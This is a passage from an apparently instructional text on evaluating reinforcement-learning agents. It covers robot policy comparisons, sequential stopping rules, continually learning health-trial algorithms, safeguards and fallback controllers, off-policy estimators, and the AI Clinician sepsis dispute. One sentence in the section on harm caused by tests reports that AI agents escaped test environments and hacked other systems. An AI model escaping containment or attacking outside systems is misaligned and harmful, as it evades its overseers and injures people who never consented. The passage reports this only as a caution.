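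*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang et al., 2026) used the same approach on a much larger scale. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, paid operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes and factories. They compared five specialised robot policies and three general AI models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The general models did about as well as the specialised policies, but no system succeeded at more than 13% of the tasks in any category.

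Tasks varied so much in difficulty that a plain success rate would partly reflect which tasks a policy happened to get. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimate an ability θ for each policy and a difficulty β for each task, with

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

If both policies fail, the estimate of β goes up, and the failure counts less against either of them.

Random subsets of 1,123 comparisons put 90% of policy pairs in the same order as the full data, and 95% agreement took 4,755. This is weak evidence that the ranking is stable, because the full data include each subset, so agreement must reach 100% as the subsets grow, even if the ranking is mostly noise. A stricter check splits the sites into two halves and ranks the policies separately in each. The halves agreed on about 85% of pairs for two of the robot types, but on only 59% for the SO-101, a cheap arm, where chance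 agreement would be 50%.

The researchers also saved trials by choosing pairs according to how much another comparison would reduce the uncertainty. If the variance for a pair is v after n comparisons, one more reduces the standard error by

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1)).

With a variance of v = 1, the fifth comparison of a pair reduces the standard error by 0.053, and the 101st reduces it by 0.0005. Concentrating comparisons on uncertain pairs gave 90% agreement after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing pairs uniformly took about 1,000.

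### Stopping early

Checking results as they come in and stopping once the difference is significant raises the false-alarm rate of an ordinary 5% test, just as comparing many pairs of algorithms does. Experimenters may do this to save time when every trial needs a person. Checking five times at equal intervals raises the rate to about 14%, and checking ten times raises it to about 19%.

If the experimenter fixes the number of checks in advance, a stricter significance threshold at each check can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. For five checks, that threshold is about 1.6%.

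Other tests allow a check after every trial. For example, to test whether robot policy A beats policy B more than half the time, we can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.4 whenever A wins and by 0.6 whenever B wins, and ignore ties. We declare A better if the score ever reaches 20.

If the policies are equally good, the average multiplier is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1, so the expected score stays at 1 however long the trial lasts. Because the score also can't be negative, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% whenever the experimenter looks. Nine wins in a row are enough to stop the trial. If A's true win rate is 70%, the trial takes roughly 40 pairs on average.

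Even when a stopping rule makes the verdict reliable, trials that stop early for success tend to overestimate the effect, because they tend to have had a lucky run. For example, an experimenter who stops after nine straight wins has observed a win rate of 100%, which is almost certainly too high.

### Agents that learn during the trial

The balloon policy stayed fixed in flight, but many deployed agents keep learning. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day. Behdin and colleagues report that its makers collect users' reactions and release an updated model every one and a half to two hours. Reinforcement learning cut the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones, provided they made the same number of requests.

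When an algorithm learns continually during a health trial, early participants influence how it treats later ones. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) sets out the plan for Oralytics, an app that works with an electric toothbrush and sends messages to people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, before the usual brushing times, the algorithm decides whether to send a message. The comparison is therefore between times when people receive a message and times when the same people don't. The designers had records of 32 people over 28 days, but none of them had received messages, so the designers couldn't tell from the records whether messages work.

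*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) reports that the main trial began in autumn 2023 and enrolled 70 participants for 70 days each, for a total of 9,800 decisions. About five people started every two weeks, so participants differed in the season when they took part and in how much the algorithm had learned before they joined.

Oralytics uses a form of Thompson sampling, according to *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024). In its basic form, this method draws a plausible value for each action based on the data so far, then takes the action with the highest value. Actions that have done well are chosen more often, which is good for participants but makes the amount of data on each action depend on earlier luck.

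A simpler algorithm shows how this can spoil a confidence interval. Suppose two messages are equally good. The algorithm sends each to 50 people and compares the average results. If the averages differ by more than one standard error of the difference, it sends only the leading message to the thousands of people who follow. Otherwise it keeps dividing them evenly between the two messages.

Chance alone will make the algorithm drop a message in 32% of such trials. The dropped message's average is too low by about 1.1 of its own standard errors, and no later data correct the error because nobody gets the message again. In the trials where a message is dropped, an ordinary 95% interval for the difference between the messages misses the true value, zero, about 13% of the time. Over all trials it misses 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and adding more people to the second stage doesn't lower that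 rate.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) prove in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that when no option is uniquely best, the usual estimate doesn't settle into a bell curve under standard bandit algorithms, however much data they collect. Confidence intervals that assume a bell curve can then be too narrow, and false alarms can be too common. A test for an effect has to handle this case correctly, because when options are equally good there is no effect to find.

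Their correction analyses each batch of users separately. Let z_b be the difference between the options in batch b, divided by its standard error in that batch. With B batches, the combined statistic is

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_B) / √B.

The algorithm fixes each option's share of a batch before any of that batch's results arrive. If the options are equal and the batches are large, each z_b therefore follows the standard bell curve, whatever happened in earlier batches, and so does Z. The method is robust to changes that affect everyone, such as a holiday week, because it only compares people within the same batch. But every batch must include people on each option, so in the example the algorithm would have to keep sending the trailing message to, say, 10% of people.

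A separate safeguard is to keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old policy for the whole trial. The difference between this group and the other users then estimates the benefit of the whole learning process. If the other users all share one learning agent, that estimate still comes from a single training run.

### Harm caused by the test

The experimenter learns most by trying actions that may turn out badly, such as keeping 10% of people on the message that seems worse. Most live trials therefore limit what the agent may try. BCOOLER explored about 5% of the time, choosing only from actions that satisfied 59 rules on its commands and that it predicted would keep temperatures and flows within 24 further limits. Tmall first trained its pricing agent on records of past prices, because an untrained one would have lost money.

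A fallback controller limits the damage when other safeguards aren't enough. In DeepMind and Trane's tests of BCOOLER, a reinforcement-learning controller for commercial cooling, Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling system by default, and BCOOLER took over only after an operator switched it on. Control returned to the rule-based controller automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by too much or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch BCOOLER off by hand, and a person had to switch it on again.

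A fallback that takes over during the hardest hours can distort the results. If the analysis leaves those hours out or credits them to the fallback, the agent's average covers only the easy hours. It is safer to count the whole day towards the controller assigned to that day, although this measures the agent and its fallback together.

Trials usually start small. Oralytics had a pilot with 10 people before the main trial. In RoboArena, a trained evaluator tries each new policy on a few tasks, ready to intervene, before the other sites receive it. The ride-hailing company Lyft ran extensive switchbacks before it released a matching algorithm that learns online. The algorithm's developers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult."

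The experimenter should also decide before the trial what will end it. A rule can require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare success, since abandoning a good policy usually does less harm than continuing with a dangerous one. The rule must also specify how to score a trial that ends early. In RoboColosseum, operators stopped a policy called LingBot-VLA v2 after one of 25 planned attempts to handle a drawer, because it was unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues scored the missing attempts as failures, which gave the policy an average of 30.4% over five tasks on that robot. Leaving out the drawer would have raised the average to 38%, rewarding the policy for unsafe behavior. But the 0% for the drawer is a penalty, not a measured success rate, because one failed attempt is weak evidence of how the other 24 would have gone.

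These precautions protect the equipment and people in the trial, but a test can also harm outsiders who never agreed to take part. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and in December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of both companies.

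## Estimating an agent's performance from data it did not collect

Hospitals, shops and websites keep records of what they did and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate the return of a new policy without running it, so it exposes nobody to an untried agent. It can replace an experiment when the old system made its choices partly at random, with known probabilities, and the new policy makes only a few decisions or differs little from the old one. Otherwise, the estimate can be wrong by more than the full range of possible returns, often with nothing in the data to reveal the error.

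### What the records must contain

The logging policy is the policy that produced the records, and the target policy is the one under study. The first requirement is coverage, which means that the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take in the same state. If the logging policy never takes one of those actions in that state, collecting more records from it won't help.

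The experimenter also needs the probability that each logged action would be chosen. A website that picks offers with a random number generator can store these probabilities, but a doctor can't supply them, so the experimenter has to estimate them from the doctor's past decisions. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that neural networks estimated them badly on records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A simpler method, which looks up the most similar past cases, gave better estimates and better evaluations.

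Finally, nothing outside the records may influence both the action and the outcome. Such an influence is called confounding. Suppose doctors treat 90 of 100 severely ill patients and 10 of 100 mildly ill ones, with these death rates:

| | Treated | Untreated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severely ill | 40% | 60% |
| Mildly ill | 5% | 10% |
| All patients | 36.5% | 15% |

The treatment lowers the death rate in both groups, but if the records omit severity, the treatment appears to more than double the death rate. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, stress that no statistical check can prove that the records include every factor like severity, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

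Extra information sometimes helps, as in the example of newborn intensive care in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. The distance to a specialist hospital affects whether a baby is admitted, and it can serve as a natural source of variation in admission if it affects the baby's health in no other way. Whether that condition holds is again a matter of judgement.

### Reweighting the logged episodes

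Importance sampling gives more weight to logged episodes that the target policy would have produced more often. Let π be the target policy and μ the logging policy. The probability that π produces a particular episode τ is

P_π(τ) = P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

The probability under μ has the same form. When we divide one by the other, everything that belongs to the environment cancels, and only the policies remain:

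w(τ) = P_π(τ) / P_μ(τ) = [π(a₁|s₁) / μ(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / μ(a_H|s_H)],

where H is the number of decisions. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know how the environment works. If we multiply each return G by its weight and average over episodes from the logging policy, the expected result is

sum over τ of P_μ(τ) × w(τ) × G(τ) = sum over τ of P_π(τ) × G(τ) = J(π).

In the maze, suppose the logging policy turned left 80% of the time and we want to evaluate one that does so 95% of the time. Episodes that went left get a weight of 0.95/0.8 = 1.1875, and those that went right get 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. With 80 returns of 6.2 and 20 of −1.9, the estimate is

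(80 × 1.1875 × 6.2 − 20 × 0.25 × 1.9) / 100 = 5.80,

which is the new policy's true expected return.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, compare this to testing a classifier. Both estimates are averages of independent terms and come with a guarantee on the error. Companies routinely use the method for tasks with a single decision per episode, such as choosing which article to show, but it works less well when each episode has many decisions.

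### The curse of horizon

Suppose the logging policy tosses a coin between two actions at every step, and the target policy always takes a particular one. Each matching action multiplies the weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and a single mismatch makes it zero. After H steps the weight is 2ᴴ with probability 1/2ᴴ and otherwise 0. Its mean is 1, the mean of its square is 2ᴴ, and so its variance is

2ᴴ − 1.

This is 1,023 for 10 steps and 1,048,575 for 20. With 1,000 logged episodes of 20 steps, there is a 99.9% chance that none matches, in which case the estimate is zero. Otherwise, it is about a thousand times too high. The estimate is still unbiased, so being unbiased does not guarantee that an estimate is close to the true value.

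The survey gives an example using a log of twelve four-step episodes about replacing a bus engine. Only one episode matches the target policy throughout, so the other eleven contribute nothing to the estimate. The matching episode has a weight of 16 and a return of 2.224, which gives an estimate of 16 × 2.224 / 12 = 2.97, compared with a true value of 2.05.

The problem is much smaller when the target policy is close to the logging policy. If no action is more than 1.05 times as likely under the target policy as under the logging policy, the weight after 20 steps is at most about 2.65. Small revisions to an existing system are therefore much easier to evaluate than a replacement.

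The problem may not show up in the data. In another of the survey's simulations, the true variance of the weights was about 73,000 for 32 steps and 5.8 billion for 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32, because the episodes with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample.

### Other estimators and their risks

A reward at step 3 can't depend on an action at step 10. Per-step importance sampling therefore multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that step, which usually reduces the variance without adding bias. It doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, such as whether a patient survives.

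Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. In the engine example, it gives 2.224, the return of the single matching episode. The estimate always lies within the range of observed returns, but it is biased when there are few episodes and undefined when none matches.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights. It trains a function Q(s, a) to predict the return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy from then on. For each logged step, the training target is

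r + γ × Q(s′, the target policy's action in s′),

where r is the logged reward and s′ the next state. The method repeats this regression until the predictions settle, then averages them over starting states. It can combine the first half of one episode with the second half of another, so it doesn't need any episode to match throughout. The risk is bias, because the function may be wrong about actions that the log seldom contains. Jiang and Xie point out that even a family of functions that includes the exact answer is often not enough. The family must also be able to represent the intermediate targets of the regressions.

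Doubly robust estimation starts from such predictions and corrects them with the logged rewards. For one decision, the estimate is

Q(s, π) + w × (r − Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, π) is the predicted return of the target policy. If the model predicts 7 for the target policy and 6 for the logged action, the logged reward is 5 and the weight is 2, this episode contributes 7 + 2 × (5 − 6) = 5. The average is right if either the predictions or the logging probabilities are right. Over many steps, the correction still involves products of ratios.

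State-ratio methods weight each reward by how often the target policy visits the state divided by how often the logging policy does, times the same ratio for the probability of the action taken. Jiang and Xie's simplest example of the curse of horizon has one state and two actions, and the logging policy chooses between them by coin toss. Both policies are always in the same state, so the state ratio is 1. The weight at each step is 2 if the logged action matches the target policy's and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1 however long the episode is. State-ratio methods require a state that contains everything relevant to the future. The experimenter also has to estimate the ratios, which is hard when there are many states.

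The survey compares these methods in a simulated programme of home visits to families. The state is one of five levels of family functioning. The logging policy visits with probabilities from 60% down to 20%, and the target policy visits with probability 90% at the two neediest levels and 10% at the others.

| Method | Typical error, 2,000 episodes of 16 steps | Error as a share of the true value, 500 episodes of 64 steps |
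| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.11 | 3% |
| State ratios | 0.21 | 13% |
| Doubly robust, with weights divided by their sum | 0.34 | 21% |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 124% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.46 | 29% |
| Per-step importance sampling | 0.60 | 206% |
| Importance sampling | 1.56 | 285% |

The ranking overstates how good fitted Q-evaluation is, because with five states its model can be exactly right. In the survey's test with a deliberately wrong model and 500 episodes of 16 steps, fitted Q-evaluation's estimates were too high by 0.38 on average. Doubly robust estimation with the same wrong model had almost no bias, but its typical error was 0.78, nearly twice that of fitted Q-evaluation. More data would reduce the doubly robust error but not the bias of fitted Q-evaluation, so doubly robust estimation should become more accurate after about 2,000 episodes.

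Wrong logging probabilities caused much larger errors. They made per-step importance sampling overestimate by 79 on average, in a task where no policy can earn more than 16. Doubly robust estimation with a correct model stayed nearly unbiased, but its typical error rose to 6.4.

The survey concludes that the best estimator depends on the problem, and that an estimator's stability across settings can be more informative than its rank in a general benchmark. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, estimate the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, which would show whether some episodes go very badly despite a good average. They prove that this takes the same sample size as conventional methods need for the average alone. The estimated distribution still can't show failures in situations that the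 log doesn't cover.

### Logs from systems that choose at random

HeartSteps, a trial of a phone app that suggests physical activity, is a favourable case because the probability of each action is known. Five times a day for 42 days, the app chose at random whether to send a suggestion, with a 60% chance of sending one. The chance that a participant would get a suggestion all 210 times is below one in 10⁴⁶, so whole-episode weights would be useless for evaluating a policy that always sends one. The survey describes an analysis by Liao and colleagues that used state ratios instead.

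With 37 participants, they estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would raise activity by about 55 steps (22%) in the following half hour, compared with sending none. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero, so the logs weren't enough to show whether the suggestions help, even with known probabilities and a method suited to long episodes.

A much larger log comes from Chess.com, which picks each puzzle uniformly at random from those near the player's level. In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026) used 1.5 billion attempts by 3.1 million players to train a policy that chooses puzzles. They estimated that it would serve beginners significantly better than the site's own rule.

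The study used one-step importance sampling, which corrects for the choice of the current puzzle but not for how different earlier puzzles would have changed the player. This keeps the variance low, but it makes the result better evidence about changing one recommendation than about months of practice under the new policy. The log also cannot show how a player would do with a puzzle far outside the range the site allowed.

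### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute about off-policy evaluation concerns a system for treating sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy on the records of about 17,000 intensive-care admissions. Every four hours, the policy recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies.

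Komorowski and colleagues tested their AI policy on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals, using weighted importance sampling. The median estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. Patients whose actual doses were close to those the policy recommended had the lowest death rate. The researchers called for clinical trials, but described the policy's value as reliably higher than that of human clinicians.

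The size of the gain is a reason for doubt. Ignoring discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, while the actual rate in those hospitals was 16.4%. According to the same paper, attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new sepsis treatments had all failed to reduce deaths.

Gottesman and colleagues examined the method on a similar task, with 19,275 patients from the database used to train the AI Clinician. Komorowski and two other creators of that system were among the co-authors. They found problems at every stage:

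- **Missing treatments.** Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway. With no records of untreated ones, the algorithm concluded that something rarely tried might be better.
- **Arbitrary states.** They sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and treated each group as a state. When they repeated the sorting from another random start, the new policy agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, the agreement was 14%.
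- **Few usable patients.** A patient may go through 20 decisions before the single outcome, and a policy that never acts at random gives zero weight to anyone whose treatment differed even once.
- **Unstable estimates.** Unweighted estimators varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of −100 to 100. A model of the patients gave steadier values of around 70, but even a policy that saved everyone would score only about 50 unless it also shortened their stays.

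They then tested whether they could use the estimators to distinguish good policies from bad ones. A weighted doubly robust method estimated a slightly higher value for the learned policy than for the doctors' treatment. But random treatment and no treatment had similar median values, with wide uncertainty. The learned policy's apparent lead disappeared when they used a weighted method without a model.

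*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* reports that, for one sepsis policy, a group of 3,855 patients had an effective sample size of only a few dozen. The group therefore provides about as much information about that policy as a very small trial, but without the trial's randomisation.

A bad policy can score better than a good one. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) considers a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Suppose 80 of 100 patients stay stable without drugs and survive. The other 20 become critical, and doctors treat them all, but 10 die. Because the policy would not have treated those 20 patients, weighted importance sampling gives them zero weight and estimates a survival rate of 100%, compared with 90% under the doctors.

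The comparison of death rates by dose is also confounded by how sick the patients are, because doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients. If a policy usually recommends moderate doses, the patients whose doses most exceed its recommendations will tend to be the sickest, and more of them will die whether or not the recommendations are good.

Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician in 2019. According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), they argued that common treatments of severely ill patients have consistently low rewards, while rare ones have high but noisy estimated values, so the algorithm may learn to recommend something dangerous. The system's creators replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), where they published further details and maintained that its recommendations were useful.

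The criticisms show that the records can't establish that the policy would benefit patients, because the same kind of calculation can favour giving no treatment. They don't prove that the policy would cause harm. Only a trial could determine whether it helps or harms patients, and the records can at most suggest that a trial is worth running.

### Choosing which data to collect

Recent work combines logs with new experiments. One idea is to estimate a policy's return by running a different policy, because some actions are more informative about that return than others. Suppose the policy being evaluated takes a shortcut 10% of the time, for a return of 100, and otherwise gets a return of 10. Its return then has a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 27.

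The best way to sample is to take each action in proportion to its probability times the size of its return. Here, the shortcut should be taken 10/19 of the time, or about 53%. Shortcut episodes then have a weight of 0.19 and the others 1.9, so every weighted return is exactly 19 and one episode is enough. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the general rule.

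To design the perfect sampling policy, the experimenter must already know the returns. In practice, rough estimates from earlier data can still reduce the variance. The rule favours actions with large losses as well as large gains, so it is better suited to a simulator than to a hospital, where those losses could harm patients.

If the rough values come from an inaccurate simulator, the sampling policy may work badly in the real world. Chen, Luo and colleagues therefore train this policy against a simulated opponent that changes the environment's rules to maximize the variance (*Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, 2026). In their experiments, these policies were less sensitive to such changes than earlier ones.

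Another approach keeps the existing log and adds a few trials where it is thin. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, call these trials probes. Let d be the share of time that the target policy spends on each combination of state and action, and q the corresponding share in the combined data. They choose probes to minimise

Ψ = the sum of d² / q,

which is 1 when the data match the target policy exactly. A limit on the squared error of the estimate is proportional to Ψ/n, where n is the number of episodes.

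Suppose a new driving agent would spend half its time in heavy traffic, but only 1% of the log is from heavy traffic. Ψ is then 25.3, and more logs of the same kind won't lower it. If a tenth of the data comes from running the new agent normally, Ψ falls to 4.5. If that tenth comes entirely from heavy traffic instead, Ψ falls to 2.6.

The method considers only patterns of visits that some policy could produce. A car, for example, has to drive into a traffic jam to be in one. The method also has to estimate the environment's rules from the log, and it updates the plan after each round of probes. In tests on a grid world, a lunar landing task and recorded traffic from the self-driving company Waymo, it gave more accurate estimates than logs alone or other ways of choosing probes did. Each probe is still a live trial, so it needs safeguards like any other.

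### Training a policy that is easier to evaluate

Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, change the policy instead of the data. They train it to maximise

expected return − β × (mean squared error of the estimated return),

where β sets the importance of accurate evaluation. Suppose one policy returns 100 with a typical estimation error of 20, and another returns 95 with an error of 5. With β = 0.05, the first scores 100 − 20 = 80 and the second 95 − 1.25 = 93.75, so training favours the second.

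The estimate comes from a neural network that takes the policy's returns in a small set of test scenarios and predicts its return from other starting states. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if this predictor is fixed, a larger β can never raise the return and may lower it. Training the predictor along with the policy reduces the conflict. On six simulated tasks, this lowered the evaluation error while returns stayed competitive.

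During training, the method needs many episodes from the intended environment to measure how wrong the predictions are. For a robot, that environment will usually be a simulator, so a policy that is easy to evaluate there may still be hard to evaluate in a real building.

### Why a learning algorithm is harder to judge from logs

All these methods evaluate a fixed policy. An agent that keeps learning chooses the data it learns from, but a log contains only data that another policy chose. Mandel, Liu and colleagues explain in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that training on 70% of a log and testing the result on the remaining 30% doesn't solve this problem, because it shows what the algorithm can learn from data it didn't choose, but not how well it would explore.

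One way to evaluate a learning algorithm is to replay logged data to it piece by piece. A simple version sorts the logged steps into queues, one for each combination of state and action. When the algorithm chooses an action, it receives the reward and next state from the first step left in the matching queue, learns from them and chooses again. The evaluation stops when the matching queue is empty.

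Each logged step is used at most once, so the algorithm receives the same kind of experience as it would in the real environment. But the stopping rule can introduce bias. Suppose the logging policy chose one action 99% of the time and the algorithm chooses it half the time. Runs in which the algorithm happens to choose the common action more often will last longer, so they will dominate the averages for later episodes.

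Two other methods accept or reject logged data according to how likely the algorithm was to act that way, one judging single steps and the other whole episodes. Accepting whole episodes works even when the state is incomplete, and a stricter version removes the stopping bias, but both use up data quickly. Mandel and colleagues tried the methods on records of 11,550 players of an educational game about fractions. In one test with four decisions per player, they could follow a learning algorithm for an average of about 261 episodes by accepting whole episodes, and about 174 by accepting single steps. Measuring how the algorithm performs after thousands of players would require running it.
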